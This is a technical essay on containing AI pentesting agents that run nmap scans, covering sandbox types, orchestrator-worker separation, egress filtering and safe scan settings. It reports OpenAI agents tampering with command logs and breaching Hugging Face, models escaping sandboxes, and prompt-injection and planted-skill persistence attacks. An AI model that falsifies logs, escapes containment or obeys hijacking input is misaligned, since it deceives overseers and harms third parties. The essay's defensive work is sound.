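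Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, as an orchestrator does with a worker. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, explains that tool calls run in the main process, but the work they start often needs to happen in an isolated environment. A developer who writes a scanning tool therefore has to make sure that nmap starts inside the sandbox rather than on the host with Inspect.

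The toolkit offers three ways to build the sandbox. Docker Compose runs groups of containers on one machine, Kubernetes runs larger, more complex sets, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI advises using a more secure sandbox as the model becomes more capable and the stakes rise. It also expects that agents may one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents at OpenAI had tampered with the software that ran their commands, so that the recorded output was false. The cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors finally see, and it is unclear how this fits with METR's finding. Either way, an operator should not rely on a log that the worker can change.

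### What each barrier shares with the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the worker still shares with the host. An ordinary container shares the host's whole kernel, so one kernel flaw may be enough for an escape.

gVisor places another program between the container and the kernel. It intercepts the container's requests and handles most of them itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. In its guide to deploying agents, Anthropic recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine to operators who need isolation at the level of the kernel.

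A virtual machine has its own kernel. Small ones, such as those made by Firecracker and Kata Containers, leave out most of an ordinary virtual machine's virtual devices, so there is less to attack. A program that takes over the inner kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. A worker on separate hardware can reach the operator's machine only over a network.

| Barrier | What the worker shares with the host | What an escape requires if the settings are safe | Main cost |
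|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw | Little |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, and often one in the kernel too | Slower programs, some of which may not work |
| Small virtual machine | The processor, memory and virtualisation software | A flaw in the virtualisation software or the host's support for it | More memory and a second kernel to update |
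| Separate hardware | A network connection and any shared accounts | A stolen login or a flaw in a service it can reach | Another machine to pay for and maintain |

Unsafe settings can defeat any of these sandboxes. A virtual machine with write access to the operator's home folder protects that folder no better than a container with the same access. A stronger barrier between the sandbox and the host also doesn't protect third parties, since OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face just as easily from a separate computer.

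### Red Hat's test of two layers

Red Hat tested this last point in July 2026 by running the same coding agent in a small virtual machine, in NVIDIA's OpenShell (which filters outgoing connections and restricts file access), and in OpenShell inside a small virtual machine.

The first attack tried to send the agent's environment variables, which can include API keys, to a server that was not on OpenShell's list. The second used a known flaw, present in the Linux kernel since 2017, to change a file shared by containers built from the same image.

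| Configuration | Sending out secrets | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine only | Succeeded | Stopped |
| OpenShell only | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

Each layer alone stopped one of the two attacks, and together they stopped both. Red Hat ran the first attack directly rather than through a prompt injection, so the result does not depend on how susceptible the model was to one.

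Red Hat sells the virtual machine layer and the platform the test ran on, so it had a commercial interest in showing that customers need both layers. It also chose attacks that matched the strengths of the two products, and it reports no repeated trials. It labels the successful kernel attack "host compromised", although the attack was shown only to have changed a harmless text file in another container. An attacker might do much worse with the same flaw, but Red Hat did not demonstrate full control of the host.

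The conclusion is still sound, because it follows from how the layers work. In an earlier article, Red Hat explains that a virtual machine forwards network traffic without filtering it, while OpenShell's protections rely on a trustworthy kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel could tamper with OpenShell itself. This is a good reason to put an egress gateway outside the worker's virtual machine, where an attacker cannot use a kernel flaw inside the machine to alter it.

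Red Hat's test did not cover the kind of route OpenAI's agents used. OpenShell allowed connections only to the server running the model, and Red Hat did not try to get secrets out through that server.

### Matching the barrier to the danger

Recent tests leave little doubt that capable models can break out of weak sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could often escape containers with known weaknesses added, and that Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at least once on every task. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), Dinaburg reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine on his computer.

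A port scan probably doesn't need a separate computer if a weak model can only choose an address from a list and start a fixed scan, and the host holds nothing especially sensitive. An attacker would first need a flaw in the scanner or its interface, so an up-to-date container with few privileges, no access to the Docker socket and a filtered network is probably enough.

A hijacked agent with a shell is more dangerous, even if its model is weak, because the attacker can supply a finished program, as in the planted-file trials. That program may exploit a kernel flaw the operator has not yet patched, so a small virtual machine seems the sensible minimum in this case. Marchand and colleagues cite similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

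A model that can find new flaws needs a stronger sandbox, because installing every update will not protect against a flaw that nobody has reported. Separate hardware with no client files or reusable logins limits what the agent gains from an escape. OpenAI also recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that one undiscovered flaw is not enough to defeat them all. The operator should limit how long the agent runs too, because in OpenAI's tests, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

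The Hugging Face breach may be weak evidence about the risks ordinary operators face, because OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and the main model was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it gives to customers could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The objection has some merit, and an operator who uses a public model for simple scans faces a much smaller risk than OpenAI did. But these are the company's own early results, and they concern agents that misbehave without an attacker's help, so they do not show how well the safeguards work when a hostile server is steering the agent. Someone who runs a downloadable model on her own machine may have none of these safeguards.

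### What stronger isolation costs

Marchand and colleagues note that many open-source agents use ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility, while large companies that run models for others typically use gVisor or small virtual machines. The extra memory a virtual machine needs hardly matters for a port scan, which spends much of its time waiting for replies, but it could matter to someone running hundreds of workers at once.

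Lost functionality is a more serious problem. gVisor does not implement every feature of the Linux kernel, and a scanner that builds its own packets needs some of the less common features. A virtual machine can give nmap full privileges on the guest kernel and none on the host's, but its virtual network may alter or drop unusual packets. An operator can test either setup before relying on it by scanning a machine whose open ports she already knows.

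Stronger isolation sometimes allows a function that would otherwise be unsafe. The University of Cambridge describes Docker's small virtual machines for agents, each with its own Docker service. An agent can start containers inside its virtual machine but cannot see or control those on the host. PentAGI's developers could use a similar arrangement instead of the host's Docker socket.

Closing the network is more disruptive. Without a package service, an agent can't install a tool it finds it needs halfway through a test, so the operator has to stop, prepare a new worker and start again. This may happen often enough in a full penetration test to be a nuisance, but the disruption is minor for reconnaissance, which uses a small and predictable set of tools.

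Anthropic says in *How we contain Claude across products* that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. It thinks that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do has grown. Its developers accept this risk because the access makes them more productive. Giving a port scanner access to the operator's files or logins brings no such gain.

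## A design that treats the worker as already compromised

Pasquini and colleagues end their audit with a design for hacking agents in which an attacker can take over the worker and still gain little. A hacking agent needs many powerful actions to do its job, and the researchers think no practical restriction on those actions could prevent every abuse by a manipulated model. They therefore assume that a determined attacker will eventually be able to run any program in the worker, and arrange the rest of the system to limit the damage.

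Pasquini and Bazyli still want developers to make models harder to manipulate, but they don't want an operator's safety to depend on it. They add that hacking agents face an unusually hard judgement, because an action that helps the agent hack the target can look just like one that lets the target hack the agent. For example, running an unfamiliar program found on a server could do either.

Researchers who study other kinds of agents start from the same assumption. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the model to a program running under an operating system, which controls what the program can do without relying on it to behave well. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a test for multi-agent systems. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority its user gave it or use a stolen credential anywhere except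 where it belongs, and it must leave a record that investigators can trace.

### Keys stay outside the worker

Pasquini and colleagues would treat anything inside the worker as public and keep every secret out of it, so an attacker there would find no keys to steal. The key for the model is easy to keep out, because only the orchestrator communicates with the model. Some reconnaissance tools need keys too, for example to search a paid database of domain names. For these, the orchestrator would add the key, call the service and pass only the answer back to the worker.

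Anthropic made a similar change to Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the engineers first put the whole agent in one container, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read the keys in its own environment. An attacker with those keys could start new sessions without restrictions. Narrower permissions would have helped, but the engineers would have had to guess what Claude could not do with a limited key, and Claude keeps getting more capable. They put the keys out of the sandbox's reach instead. When Claude uses an outside service through MCP, a separate proxy takes the credentials from a vault and makes the call.

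In Anthropic's version, the orchestrator never sees those credentials either, so an attacker who took it over could not simply copy them. This makes it safer than the design by Pasquini and colleagues, which lets the orchestrator hold the credentials.

A proxy stops a hijacked worker from stealing a key but not from misusing it. The worker can still request paid searches until the operator's budget runs out, or send harmful requests to services it has permission to use. The operator also needs to limit which requests the proxy will forward, and how many.

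### Separate networks and a login for every interface

The design puts the orchestrator and the worker on separate networks and opens only the ports they need to exchange commands, results and files. The user interface must authenticate to the orchestrator with a secret that the worker does not have.

RedAmon lacked these precautions. The service that starts its scans shared a network with the worker and accepted requests without a login. The researchers could use the worker to make this service load settings from a server they controlled. The settings named a container of their choice, which the service then started on the host's network. Putting the service on a separate network from the worker would have blocked the request, but requiring a login would have helped only if the worker did not hold the key.

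Pasquini and colleagues found no fundamental reason to run the orchestrator in a container rather than directly on the host, but they recommend a container as an extra layer of protection. If the orchestrator does run on the host, they consider a separate network mandatory.

### One route for files

The worker and orchestrator should not share folders. PentestGPT kept its settings in a folder that survived restarts, and the worker could write to it. Those settings can name a command to run every time the operator starts the program, so an attacker who had compromised the worker could add one that would run in the orchestrator.

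Pasquini and colleagues suggest replacing shared folders with a single tool that copies a chosen file from the worker into an isolated folder on the orchestrator's side. Every file passes through this tool, so the orchestrator can record each transfer, inspect the contents and, if necessary, wait for the operator's approval.

Inspection may not be enough for a full penetration test, because the operator expects to receive attack code that demonstrates the weaknesses it finds. If an attacker has altered that code and she runs it on her laptop to check a finding, the isolation will have achieved little. Reconnaissance is easier to protect. Its results are mostly addresses, ports and short pieces of text, so the orchestrator can reject anything that isn't a plain results file.

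### Output from the worker is hostile data

The worker also returns the output of each command. Pasquini and colleagues see the main danger here in the orchestrator's own code. If that code pastes the output into a shell command or a database query, an attacker may be able to take over the orchestrator without manipulating the model. As with nmap-mcp-server, the program must pass the text as data and never as part of a command.

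The output can still hijack the model, so the design also limits what the orchestrator will do at the model's request. The orchestrator should run almost no tools itself, and it should never run a tool that executes any code the model supplies, which AIRecon's orchestrator did.

Even a simple tool can be dangerous. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of a tool that saves a report under a file name chosen by the model. If the tool does not check the name, a hijacked model can choose one that points outside the reports folder and overwrite a file that the orchestrator runs later. A developer could avoid this by having the orchestrator choose the name.

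### Rules that only the user can change

Pasquini and colleagues want the operating system to enforce limits on programs and an egress gateway to enforce limits on traffic, in place of guardrails that check only the model's proposals. The orchestrator stores the gateway's rules, and neither the model nor the worker can change them, so the orchestrator must not offer the model a tool for editing its own scope.

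The researchers see little benefit in blocking specific commands inside the worker, such as those that delete files. They are willing to lose the worker because it is short-lived and holds nothing valuable.

The model may suggest a change to the rules for the operator to approve, which could be a weak point. A hijacked model might falsely report that the client's login page has moved and suggest adding an address that belongs to someone else. An operator who reads only the model's explanation may well agree, so she needs to check the address against the client's written authorisation.

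### One worker for each job

The operator should create a clean worker for each job and destroy it afterwards.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system that automates penetration testing of web applications. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator that plans the test, sandbox agents that run commands, and a validation agent that tries to exploit each suspected weakness to confirm it. All of them use the same Docker container. MAPTA creates the container at the start of a job and supplies only the credentials needed for that job. When the job ends, it removes the container and the credentials, keeping only the evidence and minimal logs.

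Sharing a container saves time because the agents do not have to reinstall tools or log in again, and each can use the files and scan results the others have left. The sandbox agents have separate contexts, so one agent's long output does not fill another's prompt.

MAPTA's agents have separate contexts, but they all share one container. If one agent runs a hostile file, the attacker controls that container and can copy the job's credentials, leave text for the next agent to read, or falsify the evidence that the validation agent sees. Validation then cannot reliably remove false findings. MAPTA could reduce this risk by validating each finding in a fresh container, though this would require repeating some setup.

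MAPTA solved 80 of 104 practice challenges, but David and Gervais used a single agent for these, so the result does not show how well sharing a container between agents works. They used the full team of agents on ten open-source applications and found 19 vulnerabilities. They do not compare shared containers with separate ones, and they report no attacks on MAPTA itself.

MAPTA also ends a job when it reaches a limit on time, cost or tool calls. The median cost was about 7 cents for a solved challenge and 36 cents for a failed one, so David and Gervais suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls, 300 seconds or 30 cents. These limits suit small web challenges but would be too tight for scanning a large network. The system should also destroy the worker when the job ends, as MAPTA does, because a program that an attacker started there can keep running after the model stops.

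### What a reset leaves behind

The orchestrator stores the agent's memory and skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) for use in later jobs, so destroying the worker does not clean them. If an attacker has added instructions to either, a model that has read those instructions will send commands to the new worker.

In RedAmon, a program in the worker could create a skill containing up to 50 kilobytes of text. RedAmon then showed the skill's description to the model with every user request. When the model chose the skill for a task, RedAmon added the full text to the model's standing instructions. The skill survived restarts and a complete rebuild of the containers.

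Pasquini and colleagues call this method soft persistence, and it also worked on Artemis. Separating the worker from the orchestrator would have stopped RedAmon's worker from creating the skill directly, but a model could still read a hostile web page and save a misleading note about it.

A human can check new skills, because agents create them rarely and each one is a readable document. In their talk, Pasquini and Bazyli put a human approval step in front of memory, skills and logs. The later paper concedes that this may not be feasible for memory, because agents write to it too often, and its authors know of no automatic check that can reliably replace human judgement.

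Approval also fails when a harmful entry looks normal. Suppose an agent saves a false note that an address belongs to the client. The operator can't tell that the note is false just by reading it. She would have to look up the address's owner, and she is unlikely to do that for hundreds of notes.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. For most reconnaissance, I would share none. An operator who scans the same network every month may want to compare results, but she can store only a list of addresses, open ports and dates, with no free text that could carry an attacker's instructions.

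### Has anyone built it and attacked it?

Pasquini and colleagues do not report building or testing their design. The argument for each boundary is strong, because each would have blocked an attack they carried out. But they designed the boundaries after finding those attacks, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to break the whole design.

The closest published test seems to be by Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tried 16 attacks on each of four general-purpose assistants, which can work with a user's files, email and calendar. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular of the four. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted file access and a network filter, blocked five of the 16 attacks.

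NemoClaw blocked the five attacks that matter most for the host and its keys. The researchers could download and run their own code in NemoClaw, but they could not read its stored credentials or environment variables, change its program files or configuration, or fetch pages from arbitrary addresses. This supports the idea that a system can lose control of its worker and still protect what is outside it.

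The 11 successful attacks included altering the agent's memory and logs and reading other users' data. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in one sandbox, so hostile code can reach its memory and logs. The design by Pasquini and colleagues would keep both outside the worker, which should prevent direct tampering, though the test cannot confirm it. The researchers also made NemoClaw send unauthorised messages through its own chat account, which it needed for its normal work.

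Anthropic's Managed Agents are another partial example. Pluto Security's review of the service, *securing claude managed agents*, reports that the network controls held up under testing and that credentials in the vault never entered the sandbox. But the default setting allows unrestricted internet access, and even with a list of permitted addresses, the sandbox can contact some of Anthropic's own infrastructure. After the Hugging Face breach, any such extra connection deserves attention.

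### What the separation costs

Pasquini and colleagues admit that their design adds complexity. An operator who now runs one container would need an orchestrator, at least one worker and a gateway, with rules for every connection between them. Port scanners that need extra privileges would get a separate container. A developer can make a mistake at any of these boundaries, as RedAmon's developer did.

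Anthropic's engineers originally chose a single container partly because it spared them from designing boundaries between services. But when a container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could not easily investigate because the container often held a customer's data. After the separation, a new container could replace a failed one. The median wait for a session's first output also fell by roughly 60 per cent, because the model no longer had to wait for a container to start.

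Someone running a single scan will hardly notice that improvement, and she may not want to build a proxy and a vault. She can still get much of the protection by keeping the model's key with the orchestrator, sharing no folders with the worker, putting the orchestrator and worker on separate networks, and deleting the worker afterwards. For a port scan, this seems well worth the effort. A full penetration test needs more connections between the parts, so the same protection takes more work.

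### What a contained worker can still do

An attacker who controls a well-isolated worker still has a computer with hacking tools and a connection to at least one target. Pasquini and colleagues say their design does not fully solve this problem. If the gateway allows connections to the client's web server, the attacker can try to damage that server. If it allows connections to a wide range of addresses, he can attack all of them.

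The attacker also has whatever the worker needs for the current job. This might include the password for a test account, the addresses of the client's internal machines or the weaknesses found so far. Pasquini and colleagues say that operators should consider everything in the worker public, but a client would not want these details published. An operator can reduce the loss by giving the worker only the part of the job it is doing, such as one group of addresses at a time.

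Finally, he can falsify the scan, because a false statement that a port is closed will pass any inspection of the output.

### NVIDIA's rules for coding agents

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, reaches similar conclusions about agents that write software. NVIDIA's team says the sandbox must block network connections to arbitrary sites, changes to files outside the agent's working folder, and changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. Like Pasquini and colleagues, the team wants the operating system to enforce these limits.

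The two sets of advice differ in several details.

| Subject | Pasquini and colleagues | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Files | No shared folders; one inspected route | Free access to a working folder, except configuration files |
| Keys | None in the worker | Only those the task needs, preferably short-lived |
| Kernel | A well-configured container is acceptable | A separate kernel is recommended |
| Replacing the sandbox | After every job | After every task, or on a schedule such as weekly |
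| Changing the agent's rules | The user may approve the model's suggestion | The user must edit the configuration files by hand |

Most of the differences exist because the two tools do different work. A coding agent has to change the programmer's files, so it needs a working folder that she also uses. A scanner doesn't need a shared folder, so the stricter rule on files barely limits it. NVIDIA's rule on configuration seems better for scanners too, because an operator rarely needs to change the scope during a job, and the rule prevents a hijacked model from persuading her to change it.

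NVIDIA is also stricter about approvals. A user must approve an exception every time it is needed, because an attacker could later exploit permission given for a legitimate reason. Frequent requests would become tiresome, so NVIDIA wants clear rules to settle most cases in advance. Some prohibitions should apply even if the user tries to override them. The guidance does not cover the risk of false or manipulated output, which NVIDIA leaves to the user.

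On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA launched a larger safety platform built around OpenShell, the sandboxing software in Red Hat's test. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, a supervisor outside the agent inspects its outgoing requests and can let it read from a service but not write to it. The platform can also keep real credentials outside the sandbox. CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* quotes NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano as saying the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if AI developers had used it in their tests.

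That is possible, but CBS News reports no test of the claim. A ban on writing might have kept OpenAI's agents from using the package service as a message board. To stop them from reaching the internet, the supervisor would also have had to recognise requests that exploited an unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that the organisations deploying the agents must write the rules themselves, and OpenAI's staff had considered the package service safe enough to allow.

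## One port scan inside a restricted sandbox

Suppose a client wants to know which servers are running in 192.0.2.0/24, a block of 256 addresses reserved for examples in internet standards. In a letter, the client authorises a scan of the 1,000 most common TCP ports on a Tuesday between 18:00 and 22:00, but excludes 192.0.2.40, where an old controller runs a laboratory's ventilation. An operator gives the job to an agent, whose model proposes an nmap scan.

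The operator already keeps her keys and files away from the worker. She has to decide which privileges nmap gets, which arguments the model can choose, and where and how fast nmap can send packets. No published test seems to cover this exact combination of limits, and the numbers below are only examples.

### Which scans need raw sockets

Nmap needs raw sockets for SYN scans, UDP scans, operating-system fingerprinting and most of its other scan types. Nmap's *TCP Connect Scan (-sT)* explains that a connect scan does not need them because it uses the same system call as a web browser. Version scanning also uses ordinary connections.

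Pasquini and colleagues write that Docker containers have no raw sockets by default, so developers must grant CAP_NET_RAW explicitly. This appears to be a mistake, because Docker's documentation lists CAP_NET_RAW among the capabilities a container has unless the operator removes them. Guerri (2023), in *CAP_NET_ADMIN for non-root user in Docker container*, printed a default container's capabilities, which included CAP_NET_RAW. Docker's list used to mix default and optional capabilities, which Cormack called "a bit unhelpful" when he separated them in *Split list of capabilities into those added by default and those not*.

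Other container software can be stricter. Red Hat gives the same default list for Docker but notes that the specification for runc, a lower-level program that starts containers, keeps only three capabilities, none of which is CAP_NET_RAW.

The mistake does not affect the escapes in the audit, which used other kinds of access. But it means several agents in the audit's list of extra privileges probably had raw sockets whether or not their developers asked for them. It could also mislead an operator into thinking that an ordinary Docker container cannot forge packets. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* recommends removing CAP_NET_RAW from any container that does not need it, because an attacker could use it to send traffic with a false origin.

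The operator removes every capability from nmap's container and adds back only CAP_NET_RAW. Red Hat says that processes inside a container cannot regain a capability that the container software dropped before the container started. Nmap can run as root here because root has much less power without the other capabilities.

She should then print the container's capabilities. A successful ping doesn't show whether the container has CAP_NET_RAW. Datadog Security Labs found in *Container security fundamentals part 3* that ping works without that capability, through a setting that Docker has enabled by default since 2020.

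Nmap and Docker both have a `--privileged` option, and confusing the two can also cause trouble. Nmap's option only tells it to assume that it has raw sockets, which is useful when it does not run as root. Docker's option turns on the privileged mode that let researchers escape from CAI.

### A container for nmap alone

Pasquini and colleagues recommend giving nmap its own container, because most security tools work without extra privileges. The model can have a shell in a general worker that lacks CAP_NET_RAW, while nmap's container accepts only requests for scans. If the model also had a shell in nmap's container, a hijacked agent could run any program with access to raw sockets.

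Nmap's reference guide similarly warns users of ordinary computers never to install nmap so that it runs with administrator privileges for every user, because other people on the machine could exploit it.

This job needs only port scans, so the operator leaves out the general worker. Without that worker, the model has nowhere to run a planted file.

### A form instead of a command line

The model requests a scan by filling in three fields. A small program, the interface, checks them and builds the nmap command.

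| Field | What the model can enter | What the interface checks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Numeric addresses, one by one or as a block | Each address is in scope and is not 192.0.2.40 |
| Ports | Whole numbers | Each port is among the 1,000 in the client's letter |
| Scan type | "Ports" or "versions" | A version scan covers only ports already found open |

The interface passes nmap a list of arguments without using a shell, which prevents command injection. It also sets the scan speed and the number of retries, and collects the results directly from nmap's output as XML, which other programs can read easily.

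The check on targets has to be strict because nmap accepts more than plain addresses. If someone adds /16 to a website's name, nmap scans the whole surrounding block of addresses. Nmap also accepts a range for each part of an address, so a short target can select machines across the whole internet. The interface therefore converts each target to numbers and compares those with the scope, instead of searching the text for suspicious characters.

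The form has no field for scripts, which nmap can run to collect more information. Nmap's developers warn that these scripts do not run in a sandbox and could damage the user's system or invade her privacy. Some of them exploit weaknesses, guess passwords or try to take a service offline. Pasquini and colleagues also leave scripts out of their interface, because a script can run arbitrary code in the one container with extra privileges. The form must also leave out the "aggressive" scan option, because it runs a default set of scripts that Nmap's developers consider intrusive.

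There are no file options either. Nmap can read targets from a file and write its results to another, replacing whatever was there.

The interface also omits options that would harm other people or make the scan harder to trace. One makes the scan seem to come from several innocent machines as well as the operator's own. Another adds text the caller chooses to each packet, which a hijacked model could use to send information out.

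Leaving out scripts means losing the useful facts that some of them collect, such as the titles of web pages. An operator who needs a script can read its code and add it as a fourth field with fixed settings. That seems better than letting the model choose any script from nmap's collection.

### Separating port scans from version scans

A connect scan needs no special capability, but it completes a connection to every open port, so the gateway has to allow full connections. A program that took over the scanner could use those connections to log in to the client's servers or attack them.

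A SYN scan needs a container with more privileges, but the gateway can allow far less traffic. According to Nmap's documentation, its TCP packets usually contain only a header, about 40 bytes long, so the gateway can block every outgoing TCP packet that carries data. Nmap still finds the open ports, but a hijacked scanner cannot send a password or an ordinary web request.

The SYN scan is also easier on the target. A connect scan sends more packets for the same information, and many services record each connection in their logs. According to Nmap's documentation, a few badly written services crash when a client connects and then disconnects without sending anything.

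The operator therefore runs the job in two stages. In the first, the container with CAP_NET_RAW looks for open ports and can send only empty packets. In the second, a second container without that capability makes full connections to the open ports to identify the software. If the first stage finds 60 open ports, the gateway allows the second container to contact only those 60.

The client should approve version scanning separately because it sends real requests to unfamiliar services. Nmap skips port 9100 in version scans because some printers print whatever arrives there, which could produce dozens of pages of meaningless text. According to Nmap's documentation, leaving out version scanning reduces the risk of crashes far more than adjusting the scan speed.

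### What the egress gateway lets through

The gateway is default-deny, so it blocks any packet the rules do not allow. During the first stage, it applies these rules from top to bottom.

| Packet from the scanner | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| Has a source address that is not the scanner's | Drops and records it |
| Is going to 192.0.2.40 | Refuses and records it |
| Is a TCP packet carrying data | Refuses and records it |
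| Is an empty TCP packet to an authorised port, or a plain ping, elsewhere in 192.0.2.0/24 | Forwards it, within the speed limit |
| Is anything else, including name lookups and IPv6 traffic | Refuses and records it |

The gateway forwards packets only between 18:00 and 22:00 on the Tuesday in the letter.

When the gateway refuses a packet, it sends the scanner an error message. Dropping the packet silently would slow the scan considerably, because nmap retries a probe several times if it gets no reply. Nmap lists the port as filtered in both cases, but its XML output also gives the reason, and the gateway's log shows which probes never left the sandbox. The gateway silently drops packets with a forged source address, because the error message would go to that address.

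Pasquini and colleagues route nmap's traffic through a gateway they call an egress proxy. They do not say what kind of proxy it is, but an ordinary web proxy would not work for this scan. A web proxy receives a request to contact a website, opens its own connection to that site and returns the content, so it cannot forward a single SYN packet that nmap has constructed itself.

Nmap has a proxy option, but according to its reference guide, the option has no effect on host discovery, port scanning or operating-system fingerprinting. An operator who relied on it might think all her traffic went through the proxy when the port scan had gone straight to the target. If a proxy instead intercepts connections automatically and accepts each one before contacting the target, nmap may wrongly list every port as open.

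The gateway therefore has to be a packet filter, which examines each packet's addresses, type and size before forwarding it unchanged. The host's firewall can do this if the scanner is not on the host's network and lacks CAP_NET_ADMIN. A filter on a separate machine is safer because it keeps working if an attacker takes over the host.

### Turning names into addresses

Clients often authorise hostnames instead of IP addresses. If the letter also listed shop.example, the orchestrator would look up the name once, before the scan. The operator would compare the IP address with the client's records, and only that address would go to the interface and the gateway.

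Otherwise, the address could change between the check and the scan, since the name's owner can change it at any time. Some names also have several addresses, and nmap scans only the first by default. The operator's check matters because the gateway cannot detect that a name leads to the wrong company, as one did in Irregular's exercise.

Fixing the addresses in advance also removes the scanner's need for a name server. Nmap normally looks up the names of the machines it finds, so the interface turns this off. Otherwise, an attacker could use name lookups to send information out of the sandbox, and the owner of an address could choose the name that appears in the results. The orchestrator can look up the names separately before the scan so the operator can check them for unfamiliar companies.

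### Internal addresses and shared servers

Some addresses should stay blocked whatever the model or a name server returns, including the operator's own network, the orchestrator and the metadata service that many cloud providers offer at 169.254.169.254. A program on a cloud machine can use this service to read the machine's settings and often to get temporary login credentials. The default-deny rule already blocks the metadata service in this example, but a separate permanent block protects against a later job with a badly written scope.

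Different organisations reuse the same private addresses, so if a client authorises 10.20.0.0/16, machines in the operator's office may also have addresses in that range. The gateway therefore has to check which network a packet will leave through as well as its destination. For an internal scan, this usually means allowing those addresses only through the encrypted connection to the client.

On shared hosting, hundreds of websites with different owners may use the same server and address. The owner of one site can authorise tests of that site, but a port scan probes the whole server, and an empty packet contains no website name for the gateway to check. The operator needs permission from whoever runs the server and should otherwise leave the address out of the scan.

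Cloud providers also reassign addresses. A client might give up a rented machine on Monday, and another customer could have its address on Tuesday. The time limit on the gateway helps, but the operator should still confirm the list shortly before the scan.

### How long the scan should take

Scanning 256 addresses on 1,000 ports each takes 256,000 probes. At 200 probes a second, that takes 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes. Scanning all 65,535 ports at the same speed would take about 23 hours, which exceeds the client's four-hour window. Finishing within the window would require almost 1,200 probes a second.

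These figures don't include retries. Nmap allows up to ten retries per probe by default, although it usually makes only one on a reliable network. If no machine answered and nmap used all ten, the 21-minute scan would take nearly four hours. With a limit of two retries, it could take a little over an hour.

The scan may also finish much sooner, because nmap first checks which machines respond and normally scans only those. If 40 respond, it sends 40,000 probes in less than four minutes.

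Nmap applies the limit of 200 probes a second to the whole scan, so if only one machine is live, all 1,000 probes could reach it in five seconds. To protect each machine, the interface also sets a delay of a tenth of a second between probes to the same machine, which allows at most ten a second. This slows the scan when few machines are live, but there is plenty of time in the window.

The gateway has to enforce its own limits, since a hijacked worker can ignore nmap's settings. An agent could also start ten scans at once, each within its limit, and send 2,000 probes a second in total. In this example, the gateway allows 250 packets a second overall and 20 to any one address. These limits are somewhat higher than nmap's because nmap's sending rate may briefly exceed its maximum, according to its documentation. If the gateway blocked those extra packets, nmap could mark ports as filtered by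 mistake.

### Machines that a scan can disturb

At 40 bytes each, 200 packets a second is about 8 kilobytes a second, a trivial load for a modern network. But some industrial equipment has failed under very light scans. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a ping sweep, a check for which machines answer, on a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm that had been on standby swung around 180 degrees. NIST took the story from a Sandia National Laboratories report (2005), which adds that someone was in the room but out of the arm's reach.

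In another case, a ping sweep for an inventory froze a system that controlled chip production and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. NIST also describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the pipeline control system and locked up that system, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

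These three accounts are more than 20 years old and do not name the companies or equipment. Newer equipment may well be sturdier, but the problem has not disappeared. Northwest State's *Nmap*, an undated college lab note that cites the 2023 edition of NIST's guide, has students run a scan that crashes an industrial controller so they learn to be careful.

A speed limit would probably not have prevented the accidents with the robotic arm and the wafers, since a ping sweep usually sends only a few packets to each machine. The operator has to keep such equipment out of the scan, so the gateway blocks even a ping to the ventilation controller. A destination filter could have stopped the consultants at the gas utility from reaching the control system if that system had its own addresses.

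Scan speed matters for other equipment. In 2006, two water pumps failed at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant after their controllers stopped responding, and staff had to shut down a reactor by hand. Later tests showed that the controllers crashed when they received too much traffic, though NIST does not say that anyone was scanning the network.

The client can exclude only the fragile machines it knows about, and it may have ordered the inventory because it does not know what is on its network. The operator can start with ten addresses while the client's staff watch for problems, then continue with the rest. For a network full of industrial equipment, recording existing traffic and sending no probes may be better.

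### Time, output, money and a way to stop

The operator limits the whole scan to 90 minutes, after which the orchestrator destroys the container and marks the results as incomplete. Nmap can also stop scanning individual slow machines, but it then prints no port results for them. The orchestrator has to list those machines as unfinished, or the client might think they have no open ports.

The container also has fixed limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes it can run. The operator can set these limits by measuring what a scan of her own test network uses and adding a margin. The scanner's program files are read-only, and the container has no permanent storage.

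The scan's output needs a size limit because the target influences how long it is. A hostile machine can make every port appear open and, during a version scan, return long text from each. The orchestrator stores up to 20 megabytes of XML and gives the model only a short table, which also reduces the bill because the model reads less text. If one machine seems to have more than 100 open ports, the table gives the number instead of listing them all.

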